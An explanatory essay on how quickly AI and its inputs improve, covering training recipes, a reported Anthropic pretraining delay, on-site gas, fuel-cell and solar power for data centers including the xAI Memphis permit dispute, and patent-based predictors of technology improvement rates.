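An AI model's weights depend heavily on one another. In McNerney and colleagues' model, a technology improves slowly if each change affects many parts, so an AI model with billions of interacting weights should be almost impossible to improve.

However, training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights at once, instead of improving them by trial and error. This is like having every dial on Simon's safe show which way to turn, given the current positions of the others. The dependence between weights therefore does not slow training in the way the model predicts.

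People use trial and error on the training recipe, which consists of the data, the architecture (how the weights connect) and the training code. These parts are easier to change separately than the weights are. One team can test a new way to filter data while another tests a faster way to run the code, and the company can combine the changes that work. The recipe is therefore a better place than the weights to look for design complexity.

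But the recipe is not fully modular. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best amount of data depends on the size of the model. The benefit of a new architecture can depend on the amount of computing. Engineers also have to test successful changes together, because two that help separately may interfere with each other. Nobody has measured how strongly the parts of a recipe interact across many companies, so fast progress in AI is not good evidence for or against the complexity model.

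A model's dense weights matter more once it is finished, because engineers can't replace its knowledge of chemistry as they would replace a pump, and training it to behave differently in one situation can change its behavior in others. Many large models consist partly of "experts," groups of weights that are active only for some tokens, but companies usually train the experts together and can't swap one for another model's. Some additions are easier to separate, such as small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to a task while the original weights stay fixed.

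### Moving one training run

There are so few frontier training runs that a single decision can affect a noticeable share of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he announces that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says no incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

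Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was just a natural gap between training runs, when Anthropic could improve models it had already pretrained. Outsiders can't easily check this.

The six-week delay may set AI progress back by much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

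The estimate is probably so small mainly because it assumes that research continues during the delay. Anthropic can use the six weeks to run small experiments, improve existing models and refine the training recipe for the delayed run. A six-week delay in building a reactor, by contrast, usually means six weeks without its electricity.

Shorter delays could matter more if companies repeated them. Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a company may use each new frontier model to help develop the next, and Anthropic will try one of 14 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait for every model, as AI takes over more research, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay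 superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second is not independent support for the first. Gould and Bostock also point out that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is usually only slightly worse.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If most learning comes from small experiments, having fewer people to run them could slow progress more than starting one large run six weeks late.

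## Powering AI data centers with small on-site units

Companies can build a large data center in 18 to 36 months, but the transmission lines to supply it can take five to ten years, according to Quartz (2026). Many developers therefore install their own generators on site, and most of the generators they buy are small. This can get a data center running years earlier. Whether it also makes electricity cheaper over time depends on the type of generator.

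### Why developers don't wait for the grid

In parts of Virginia, connecting a new data center to the grid now takes up to seven years, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*. By November 2025, large customers had asked the Texas grid operator for about 226 gigawatts, nearly four times as much as at the end of 2024. Many of these requests will never lead to a connection. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that one Ohio utility had requests for 35 gigawatts in 2024, 68% of which had no land secured. Planners have to study speculative requests too, which delays the serious ones.

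Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud company earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year from each gigawatt. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that an off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or roughly five months of that revenue. They also give a much higher revenue figure of $100 billion for companies that sell access to leading models. Even at the lower figure, a two-year wait for power forgoes four to five times as much revenue as the plant costs, though the lost profit would be smaller.

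On-site power is growing quickly from a small base. Thomas, who runs the research firm Cleanview, counted about 2 gigawatts in operation at American data centers in mid-2026 and expected about 3 by the end of the year. By the fall, Cleanview had counted 4.9 gigawatts of on-site gas generation, with another 15.8 under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

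Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to supply only about 3 gigawatts of computing equipment by the end of 2026. That is probably consistent with the figure of 4.9 gigawatts of generators, because a site needs extra generators to power cooling and to serve as spares. A campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 2.3 gigawatts of engines for 1.4 gigawatts of computing. At that ratio, 4.9 gigawatts of generators would supply 3.0 gigawatts of computing.

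Developers have announced over 115 gigawatts, but that total is a poor guide to how much they will build. In mid-2026, 60% of the capacity on Thomas's list had no permit and was not under construction.

### Small gas turbines and the Memphis dispute

Pandey and colleagues collected typical prices and delivery times for gas-fueled generators in December 2025:

| Generator | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt, installed | Time to get power |
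|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbine | 5 to 60 megawatts | $1,500 to $2,000 | 12 to 36 months for delivery, then often 2 to 4 weeks |
| Piston engine | 3 to 20 megawatts | $1,700 to $2,000 | 15 to 24 months for delivery, then weeks for small engines and up to 10 months for large ones |
| Fuel cell | 325 kilowatts | $3,000 to $4,000 | A few weeks after delivery |

Small turbines supplied nearly all the on-site power in mid-2026. Some are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, and trucks can deliver them. Thomas found roughly 2 gigawatts in operation, about three-quarters of which (1,498 megawatts) belonged to xAI, now SpaceXAI, at its two Colossus data centers around Memphis.

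Colossus 2's chips are in Tennessee, but its power plant is just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality, the state normally requires an air permit before anyone builds a new stationary source of pollution. In July 2025, however, the department wrote to xAI that it considered the planned turbines "mobile," because they would stay on flatbed trailers, and "temporary," because each would remain for less than 12 months. The letter, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025), relied on information from xAI.

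The NAACP (2026), a civil rights organization, alleges in a court complaint that xAI installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 and ran them without the required permits. The Mississippi Free Press reported that in March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines to replace them. A state official told Our Tupelo that modeling by the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed the area would still meet national air standards.

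The permit did not settle whether xAI had needed one earlier. On October 30, a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's suit and rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were mobile sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

The Southaven project was therefore fast partly because the state decided not to require a permit. The turbines' small size made that decision possible, since a 400-megawatt turbine is too large for a flatbed trailer. But a developer elsewhere could buy the same turbines and still wait a year or more for approval.

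### Piston engines

Piston engines work like car engines but are much larger. The Shackelford County campus, which OpenAI will use, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the campus was about to start operating.

Engines have become more popular as turbine makers have run out of delivery slots. They run at lower temperatures than turbines, so they need fewer of the rare alloys that limit turbine production. More companies can make them, and utilities rarely compete to buy them. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, and INNIO plans to increase its capacity from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030.

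Hausfather (2026), in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, estimates that engines emit slightly more greenhouse gas than small turbines, equivalent to about 740 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour compared with 705. These figures include leaks of methane, the main component of natural gas. About 2.8% of the methane that enters an engine escapes unburned.

### Fuel cells

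A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. It still produces carbon dioxide, but very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog. Hausfather estimates that its total greenhouse gas emissions are 7% to 10% above the US grid average, while those of engines and small turbines are 63% to 80% above the grid averages he compared. Fuel cells also use less gas, but their stacks, the parts where the reaction happens, need replacing every five to six years.

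Cleaner equipment can still face permit problems. A 72.9-megawatt installation for an Amazon data center in Hilliard, Ohio, had emissions low enough to avoid the strictest federal review, but it needed a state air permit and separate site approval. The city appealed the air permit in November 2025.

A much larger project in New Mexico, Project Jupiter, switched to fuel cells because of permits. Its developer originally applied for two turbine plants, each designed to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that would trigger a major federal review. One plant could have emitted 521 tons at full output, and the developer asked for a legal limit of 248.9. The state thought a limit that close to the threshold would be unenforceable, and the developer lowered the proposed limit to 245 tons.

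After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and proposed 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons. New Mexico's Supreme Court paused the new permit case in August and refused in September to lift the pause. Nobody has run a fuel cell plant of this size. The largest one operating at the end of 2025 produced tens of megawatts.

### Solar panels and batteries

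Solar panels need no fuel, pipeline or air permit. The developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 megawatts of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries since June 2025. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. That equals about 70 hours of outages a year, compared with six for the average American grid. The site has a grid connection as backup, so the figure is weak evidence of how solar panels and batteries would perform alone.

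A site that uses a constant gigawatt would need at least 4 gigawatts of solar panels, if they produce a quarter of their rated power on average, and 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to cover 16 hours without enough sun. At an assumed $1,200 per kilowatt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for installed batteries, that would cost $8 billion, or $8,000 per kilowatt of steady supply. At six acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 24,000 acres, about 27 times the area Epoch AI gives for the whole Abilene site. Getting through several cloudy days would require more equipment or a backup such as gas.

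Batteries only store electricity, but they can make other sources more useful. At the first Colossus site, the chips' power use jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which threatened to wear out the turbine shafts. xAI added batteries to absorb the swings. A planned Meta plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have 176 battery containers that can supply 339 megawatts for two hours. Each container supplies about 2 megawatts, so batteries can be added in steps as small as those of small engines.

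Batteries may also help a data center connect to the grid sooner. Grids usually have spare capacity except when demand is high, so a site that runs on batteries during those hours needs less new generation. Michigan regulators approved contracts for nearly 1.4 gigawatts of storage to help power an Oracle data center, according to S&P Global. The contracts are with the local utility, so the storage supports the grid rather than replacing it.

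### Large gas plants, restarted reactors and the grid

The most efficient gas plants use turbines of around 400 megawatts and make extra electricity from the exhaust heat. They convert more than 60% of the gas's energy into electricity, while a small turbine needs 50% to 80% more gas for the same output. If gas costs $4 per million BTU, fuel costs about $23 per megawatt-hour at the large plant and $34 to $41 at the small one. A gigawatt site using small turbines would therefore pay $100 million to $160 million more for fuel a year. This is around 1% of what an AI cloud company earns from a gigawatt in that time, so a developer has little reason to wait for a more efficient plant.

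Quartz reports delays of up to seven years for turbines, and a large plant takes about two more years to build after they arrive. Only one of the 59 projects Thomas reviewed planned to use these turbines on site.

Restarting a closed reactor avoids most of the construction. In 2024, Constellation Energy agreed to restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island and sell its electricity to Microsoft. Constellation expected the restart to cost $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt, roughly the price of a small gas turbine. But the United States has only a few closed reactors fit to restart, and new small modular reactors will arrive too late for data centers planned today.

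A grid connection is usually the cheapest option for a company that can get one. It can also be reliable enough to replace on-site equipment. For its Fairwater site in Atlanta, Microsoft chose a location with dependable utility power and did not install on-site generators for its AI chips. Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary (2026) argue in *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* that the grid is also cleaner and that utilities could connect data centers quickly enough. Comparisons based on the grid's average emissions make it look slightly cleaner than it may be, since utilities may build new gas plants to meet the extra demand. But Hausfather found that, in Wyoming, on-site engines and small turbines would emit 55% to 64% more than even a new, efficient gas plant on the grid.

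### One gigawatt from units of three sizes

Suppose a data center needs a constant gigawatt from its own gas generators and can choose between 2-megawatt engines, 30-megawatt turbines and 500-megawatt units. The table assumes that each unit is out of service 5% of the time and that units fail independently. The reliability target is 99.93%, the average for the American grid.

| | 2 megawatts | 30 megawatts | 500 megawatts |
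|---|---|---|---|
| Units needed if none ever fails | 500 | 34 | 2 |
| Units needed to cover one failure | 501 | 35 | 3 |
| Units needed to supply a gigawatt 99.93% of the time | about 545 | 42 | 4 |
| Capacity beyond one gigawatt at that reliability | 9% | 26% | 100% |
| First power if ordered in late 2026 | 2028 | 2028 to after 2030 | 2032 or later |

The small engines need more than one spare, because about 27 of the 545 would be out of service at any time, but they still need far less spare capacity than the large units. If all three types cost the same per kilowatt, the four large units would cost 84% more in total than the engines. The large units would have to be about 45% cheaper per kilowatt to match the engines' total cost.

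The large units look better if the buyer can accept occasional interruptions. Two of them would supply at least half the site's power 99.75% of the time, and a company training a model can save its progress and resume later. A grid connection would also reduce the need for spares, because thousands of other generators could cover a failure.

Small engines take more work to maintain. If each needs servicing every 2,000 hours, crews would do about 40 services a week.

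The engines' small size does not seem to raise their cost per kilowatt. Under the 0.6 rule, a 2-megawatt unit should cost about three times as much per kilowatt as a 30-megawatt one. Yet Pandey and colleagues give nearly the same price range for engines of 3 to 5 megawatts as for turbines of 30 to 60. Mass production may make up for the smaller size, although engines and turbines are different machines, and shortages affect the prices of both.

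### Starting sooner, growing in steps and getting cheaper

People often conflate three possible benefits of small units for data centers. The units may let a data center start sooner, they may let it add power in steps, or they may become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience.

How soon a data center can start running depends on how quickly its power units can be installed and whether any are available. xAI avoided the wait for new turbines by renting its first ones. Buyers who can't rent now face long queues even for small turbines. Holbrook and colleagues report that the earliest available turbine deliveries are after 2030, and that one buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% with other costs, to take over an earlier delivery slot. Analysts at the bank Jefferies are more optimistic about smaller on-site systems. They expect makers to have sold about 65% of their 2028 output and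 33% of their 2029 output, compared with over 90% and 70% for large turbines, according to Latitude Media. The smaller systems probably include engines and fuel cells, which are easier to get.

Adding capacity in steps is a more dependable benefit of small units. A data hall at Abilene has about 26 megawatts of computing equipment, so a developer can add roughly one 30-megawatt turbine for each hall. The developer can stop after any hall, keep the turbines as backup when a grid connection arrives, or sell them. With 500-megawatt units, the developer has to pay for a whole unit before the first hall opens.

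Small gas turbines are unlikely to get much cheaper with experience, because their makers already have so much of it. GE and Siemens together shipped about 385 gigawatts of gas turbines from 2006 to 2016. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site power at AI data centers. Even if all of those orders were for turbines, they would raise that total by only about a fifth, or a quarter of a doubling. Sweerts and colleagues' line predicts a learning rate of about 12% for a 30-megawatt unit, meaning that costs fall 12% with each doubling of production, so the extra orders would cut costs by about 3%. The true figure is probably lower, because the 385 gigawatts leaves out the many turbines built before 2006 and after 2016.

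For now, prices are rising. Turbine makers have been slow to expand because they remember earlier busts. GE shipped over 60 gigawatts in 2001 but less than 10 a year at its low point between 2017 and 2022. Four companies make most Western turbine blades, and they also supply jet engine makers. A shortage at a specialized factory can therefore delay small turbines, much as it can delay AI chips.

Fuel cells have more room to improve because manufacturers have made so few. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, produced about 1 gigawatt a year in mid-2026, so a few large orders could double its cumulative output. Solar panels and batteries may offer all three advantages, since crews can install them quickly and in stages, and their costs have been falling for a long time.

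### Limits that don't depend on unit size

Air permits depend mainly on a plant's total emissions. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a 250-megawatt plant emitting 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour would produce 241 tons if it ran constantly for a year. At the same rate, a gigawatt would produce about 960 tons, nearly four times the 250-ton permit threshold, whether it came from two units or 500. In some areas with poor air quality, such as Dallas and Houston, the threshold is only 25 tons.

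Gas supply is also a problem for the whole site. A gigawatt of engines needs about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, and one pipeline may have to deliver all of it. A pipeline consists of repeated pieces, but it delivers no gas until the last piece is in place. The pipeline for Project Jupiter was due in August 2026, but its builder still had no approved route when that date passed. The builder now expects to finish in February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May.

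A shared pipeline also weakens the reliability calculation, because a gas interruption can stop every generator at once. A target of 99.93% allows about six hours of outages a year, so one 12-hour interruption would use up two years' allowance, however many spare units the site had. Stored fuel or a second pipeline would help but add cost. A site without a grid connection must also keep its own voltage and frequency stable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that veteran energy developers think key engineering problems remain unsolved.

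These limits help explain why forecasts differ so much. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) reports a projection that on-site power will meet 22.5 gigawatts of new American data center demand from 2026 to 2030, or about 36% of the total. SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. In Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*, Tim Hade, an executive at the energy company Voltus, calls a related forecast of over 40 gigawatts by 2028 a fantasy. He expects data centers that reduce their power use at busy times to matter more over the next three to five years.

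Recent growth supports the higher forecasts. Thomas's low estimate for the end of 2027 was 5 gigawatts, and Cleanview's count had nearly reached that more than a year early. But xAI built much of the early capacity with trailer-mounted turbines. A court may still rule that those turbines needed permits, and few other developers can count on getting power that way.

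## Is digital versus physical the right division?

Gas turbines are unlikely to get much cheaper, while the AI models they power get cheaper every few months. People often explain this by saying that models are digital and turbines are physical. Some forecasters conclude that AI should improve and spread as computing has. Others reply that it can't, because it depends on chip factories, buildings and power plants.

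### The case for each label

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a well-known advocate of forecasting from computing's record. In The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he calls computation the most important example of a "law of accelerating returns" and traces its exponential growth back to the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. He counts chips as the fifth technology to continue the trend, so the trend might outlast them as it outlasted the previous four.

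Forecasts about computing have also held up well. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they expected by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports that a panel judged about 80% of the computer and communication forecasts correct, but no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields. This is a good reason to treat computing separately, although a technology can be easy to predict without improving quickly.

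Recent versions of the argument concern software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that researchers can use a better AI system almost immediately to develop the next one, while better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI software has a lot of room to improve, since language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do. It estimates that a feedback loop of AI improving AI software could add a millionfold increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) within a decade.

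One argument for treating AI research as partly physical is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labor can replace computing power. In its main model, the two are strong substitutes, so AI systems that do research could make up for a shortage of chips. In its alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI systems, they are strong complements, so extra labor achieves very little without more chips. The paper doesn't settle which model is right, so it supports the argument only if progress depends on very large experiments.

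### A two-by-two test

If some technologies do better because they are digital, those in the same row of the table below should have similar records. If unit size is the reason, those in the same column should have similar records.

| | Granular | Lumpy |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital** | Consumer software, copies of AI models. Measured: prices of AI models. Mostly anecdote: other software. | Large IT projects, frontier training runs. Measured: cost overruns of IT projects. Mostly anecdote: how fast either improves. |
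| **Physical** | Solar panels, batteries, DNA sequencing. Measured: gains of 7% to 29% a year. | Nuclear reactors. Measured: construction costs that rose in most countries and stayed flat in China after an early fall. |

The rates for the physical, granular technologies come from *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020). The energy a kilogram of battery can store rose by 7% a year, the solar capacity a dollar buys by 9.5%, and the amount of DNA a dollar can sequence by 29%. These are continuous rates, which compound to slightly more over a year. The series for batteries and sequencing end in 2004 and the one for solar panels ends in 2009, so they leave out a lot of later progress.

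The physical row therefore contains technologies with very different records, and the digital row may too. Large IT projects overrun their budgets about as badly as reactors do, but nobody seems to have measured whether each new payroll system costs less than the last.

Data on consumer software is also scarce. Anuraag Singh, a researcher at MIT, told MIT News that long-run measurements of software performance "have rarely, if ever, been made" (*A comprehensive study of technological change*). AI models are an exception. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen by 40% to 92% a year, depending on the method.

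The table shows that physical technologies can improve quickly. It has no measured rates of improvement for lumpy digital technologies, so we can't tell from it whether they improve slowly.

### Computing's record is mostly about hardware

Triulzi and Magee's full dataset allows a more direct test. Of its 30 technologies, eight process, store or transmit information, and their performance improved by an average of 38% a year. The other 22 averaged 16%. Across all possible pairs of one technology from each group, the information technology improved faster in 85%, so the digital label does help predict how fast a technology improves.

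However, all eight are manufactured hardware, such as chips, disks and cables, so the fast progress that people attribute to computing being digital happened largely in physical products. The rate of progress also depends on the measure. The number of transistors on a processor grew by 36% a year, but the price of a transistor has fallen at a rate closer to that of solar panel prices.

Information hardware may still be easier to improve, because low-power devices are easier to divide into independent parts. *Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2002) compares the labor needed to design a microprocessor and an airplane with 3 million parts each. About 300 people could design the microprocessor in three years, while the airplane might take 5,000 people five years, or 28 times as much labor. Chip designers combine a few tested components that behave the same way in a system as they do alone.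 Digital circuits also tolerate errors. A circuit can read anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as a zero, but a jet engine's rotor will explode unless engineers balance it to within about 0.01%.

Whitney divides technologies by how much power they handle, not by whether they are digital. Electronics could replace mechanical calculators because a calculation needs very little power, but they can't replace an engine, which has to deliver power. AI hardware falls on both sides of this line. Chip logic benefits from standard components, but a rack that draws 100 kilowatts has heat and power problems more like those of a large machine.

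Unit size is a poor predictor of how fast technologies improve in this dataset. By a rough sorting, eight of the 22 physical technologies usually cost more than $100,000 per unit: aircraft, wind turbines, power lines, milling machines, chip-printing machines, industrial 3D printers, CT scanners, and MRI scanners. These eight improved by an average of 23% a year, while the 14 cheaper ones averaged 12%. MRI scanners improved by 48% a year and ordinary light bulbs by less than 5%.

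These are yearly gains in performance, so they don't contradict the link between small units and high learning rates. The measure for MRI also multiplies gains in resolution, speed and price, which makes its rate look high compared with that of a technology judged on one quality. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about applying a pattern found in energy technologies to everything else.

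Design complexity explains some of these exceptions. Basnet and Magee estimated it by counting patent words that suggest conflicts between parts. The three fastest-improving physical technologies, CT scanners, MRI scanners and 3D printers, had some of the lowest counts. Electrical telecommunications, the slowest-improving of the eight information technologies, had one of the highest.

### Predicting improvement from patents

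Patents can also be used to predict improvement without classifying technologies by hand. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, developed a method based on how patents cite one another:

1. Collect the patents for a technology and find the earlier patents they cite.
2. Measure the centrality of each cited patent, meaning how many chains of citations run through it.
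3. Compare that number with what randomly shuffled citations would produce, and rank the result against patents from the same year on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Average the ranks for the whole technology, and use the 30 technologies with known rates to convert the average into a predicted rate.

Triulzi and Magee's published estimates closely fit the formula

predicted rate ≈ e^(6.2c − 4.8)

where c is the average centrality. A centrality of 0.5 predicts improvement of about 18% a year, and each further 0.11 doubles the prediction. Centrality accounts for 64% of the variation in improvement rates, compared with about a third for the digital label in the same data.

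It still makes large errors for individual technologies:

| Technology | Measured rate per year | Rate predicted from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 9.5% | 16% |
| Batteries | 7% | 12% |
| DNA sequencing | 29% | 12% |
| Processor chips | 36% | 44% |
| Electronic computation | 33% | 102% |

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee divided nearly the whole US patent system into 1,757 technologies and applied the method to them. According to MIT News, the predicted improvement rates in the published version range from 2% to 216% a year, and more than 80% of them are below 25%. Most of the technologies predicted to improve faster than chips are based on software and algorithms.

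This is the best broad evidence for the digital side, but it consists of predictions. The method overestimated the improvement rate of electronic computation threefold, and electronic computation has the highest centrality of the 30 technologies. Because the formula is exponential, errors can be very large at the top of the scale, where most of the fast software technologies are. These may well improve faster than most hardware, but how much faster is uncertain.

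### Which predictor ranks technologies best?

One way to compare predictors is by how often each correctly picks the faster-improving of two technologies. A coin toss would be right half the time.

| Predictor | What it had to rank | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Patent centrality | Yearly improvement of 30 technologies | 82% |
| Design complexity, from words in patents | Yearly improvement of 27 technologies | about 73% |
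| Unit size | Learning rates of 41 energy technologies | about 66% |
| Digital or physical | Yearly improvement of 30 technologies | 64% |
| Complexity and customization grid | Learning rates of 12 low-carbon technologies | No independent test |

The figures for complexity and unit size are converted from published correlations, assuming roughly bell-shaped data. The unit-size figure also comes from different technologies and a different measure of progress, so its small lead over the digital label means little. The digital label scores only 64% because it can't rank two technologies with the same label, so those pairs have to be guessed. Patent centrality orders 76% of those same-label pairs correctly.

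None of these predictors has passed a test in which the predictions were made in advance. Triulzi and colleagues chose centrality after trying several measures on the same 30 technologies. To guard against a lucky choice, they repeatedly fitted the method to a random half of the technologies and tested it on the rest, using only the patents granted by a given year. This makes centrality the most convincing choice for ranking technologies. It is less useful for deciding how to speed one up. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* warns, about an earlier version of the approach, that a correlation with patent measures does not mean that they cause faster improvement.

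The grid in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* may be more useful for that purpose, because engineers can simplify a design or standardize a product.

### Scoring AI's inputs

The ratings below are also judgments, based on how companies make and use each input.

| Input | Digital or physical | Unit size | Design complexity | Need for customization | Do the properties agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
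| AI chip | Both | Small | Low for the logic, high for the manufacturing process | Low | Mostly: fast |
| Fab | Physical | Very large | High | Moderate | Yes: slow |
| Data center | Physical | Large site, small halls | Low | Moderate | **No:** large but repetitive |
| Small gas generator | Physical | Small to medium | Fairly high | Low for the machine, high for permits and gas supply | **No:** small but tied to its site |
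| Frontier training run | Digital | Very large | Moderate | Low | **No:** digital but lumpy |
| Copy of a model | Digital | Tiny | High, because the weights depend on one another | Low | **Mostly:** only complexity predicts slow progress |

The disagreements affect forecasts about training runs. A forecaster who considered only that the runs are digital would expect rapid learning, while one who considered only their unit size would expect little. Both would leave out the small experiments from which companies learn most.

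Even when the properties agree, they may not predict what a buyer cares about. Based on every property, fabs should improve slowly, yet the chips they make have improved quickly. The table also leaves out past production, which may make small gas turbines get cheaper more slowly than their size would suggest.

### Why one label for the whole fails

AI doesn't fit a single label, and the cost of a data center is the clearest example. Epoch AI originally estimated that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else. Suppose a company wants the same computing capacity every year, and each year the hardware for it gets 25% cheaper while the rest gets 5% more expensive. These rates are invented for illustration.

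| Year | Hardware | Everything else | Total | Share of "everything else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.0 billion | $14.0 billion | $44.0 billion | 32% |
| 2 | $16.9 billion | $15.4 billion | $32.3 billion | 48% |
| 4 | $9.5 billion | $17.0 billion | $26.5 billion | 64% |
| 8 | $3.0 billion | $20.7 billion | $23.7 billion | 87% |

After four years, the total has fallen by 40%. A forecaster who called the whole site digital and applied the hardware's rate would have predicted a fall of 68%, while one who called it physical and applied the other rate would have predicted a rise of 22%. No single yearly rate would stay accurate for long, because the total falls by 15% in the first year but only 8% in the fourth, and it starts rising after the eighth. As in the model in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, the part that improves most slowly comes to dominate the cost.

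More efficient chips would change the result. If the same computing needed 15% less power each year, and the cost of buildings, cooling and electrical equipment shrank in proportion, the total cost would fall by 58% in four years and the slow part would make up only 48% of the remaining cost. Companies could also shift spending, for example to sites where land and labor are cheaper or to software that needs less computing.

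A site's opening date depends on its slowest essential part, not on an average across its parts. If the chips arrive in one year but the only power connection takes three, the site opens in three years, even if the connection is a small share of the cost.
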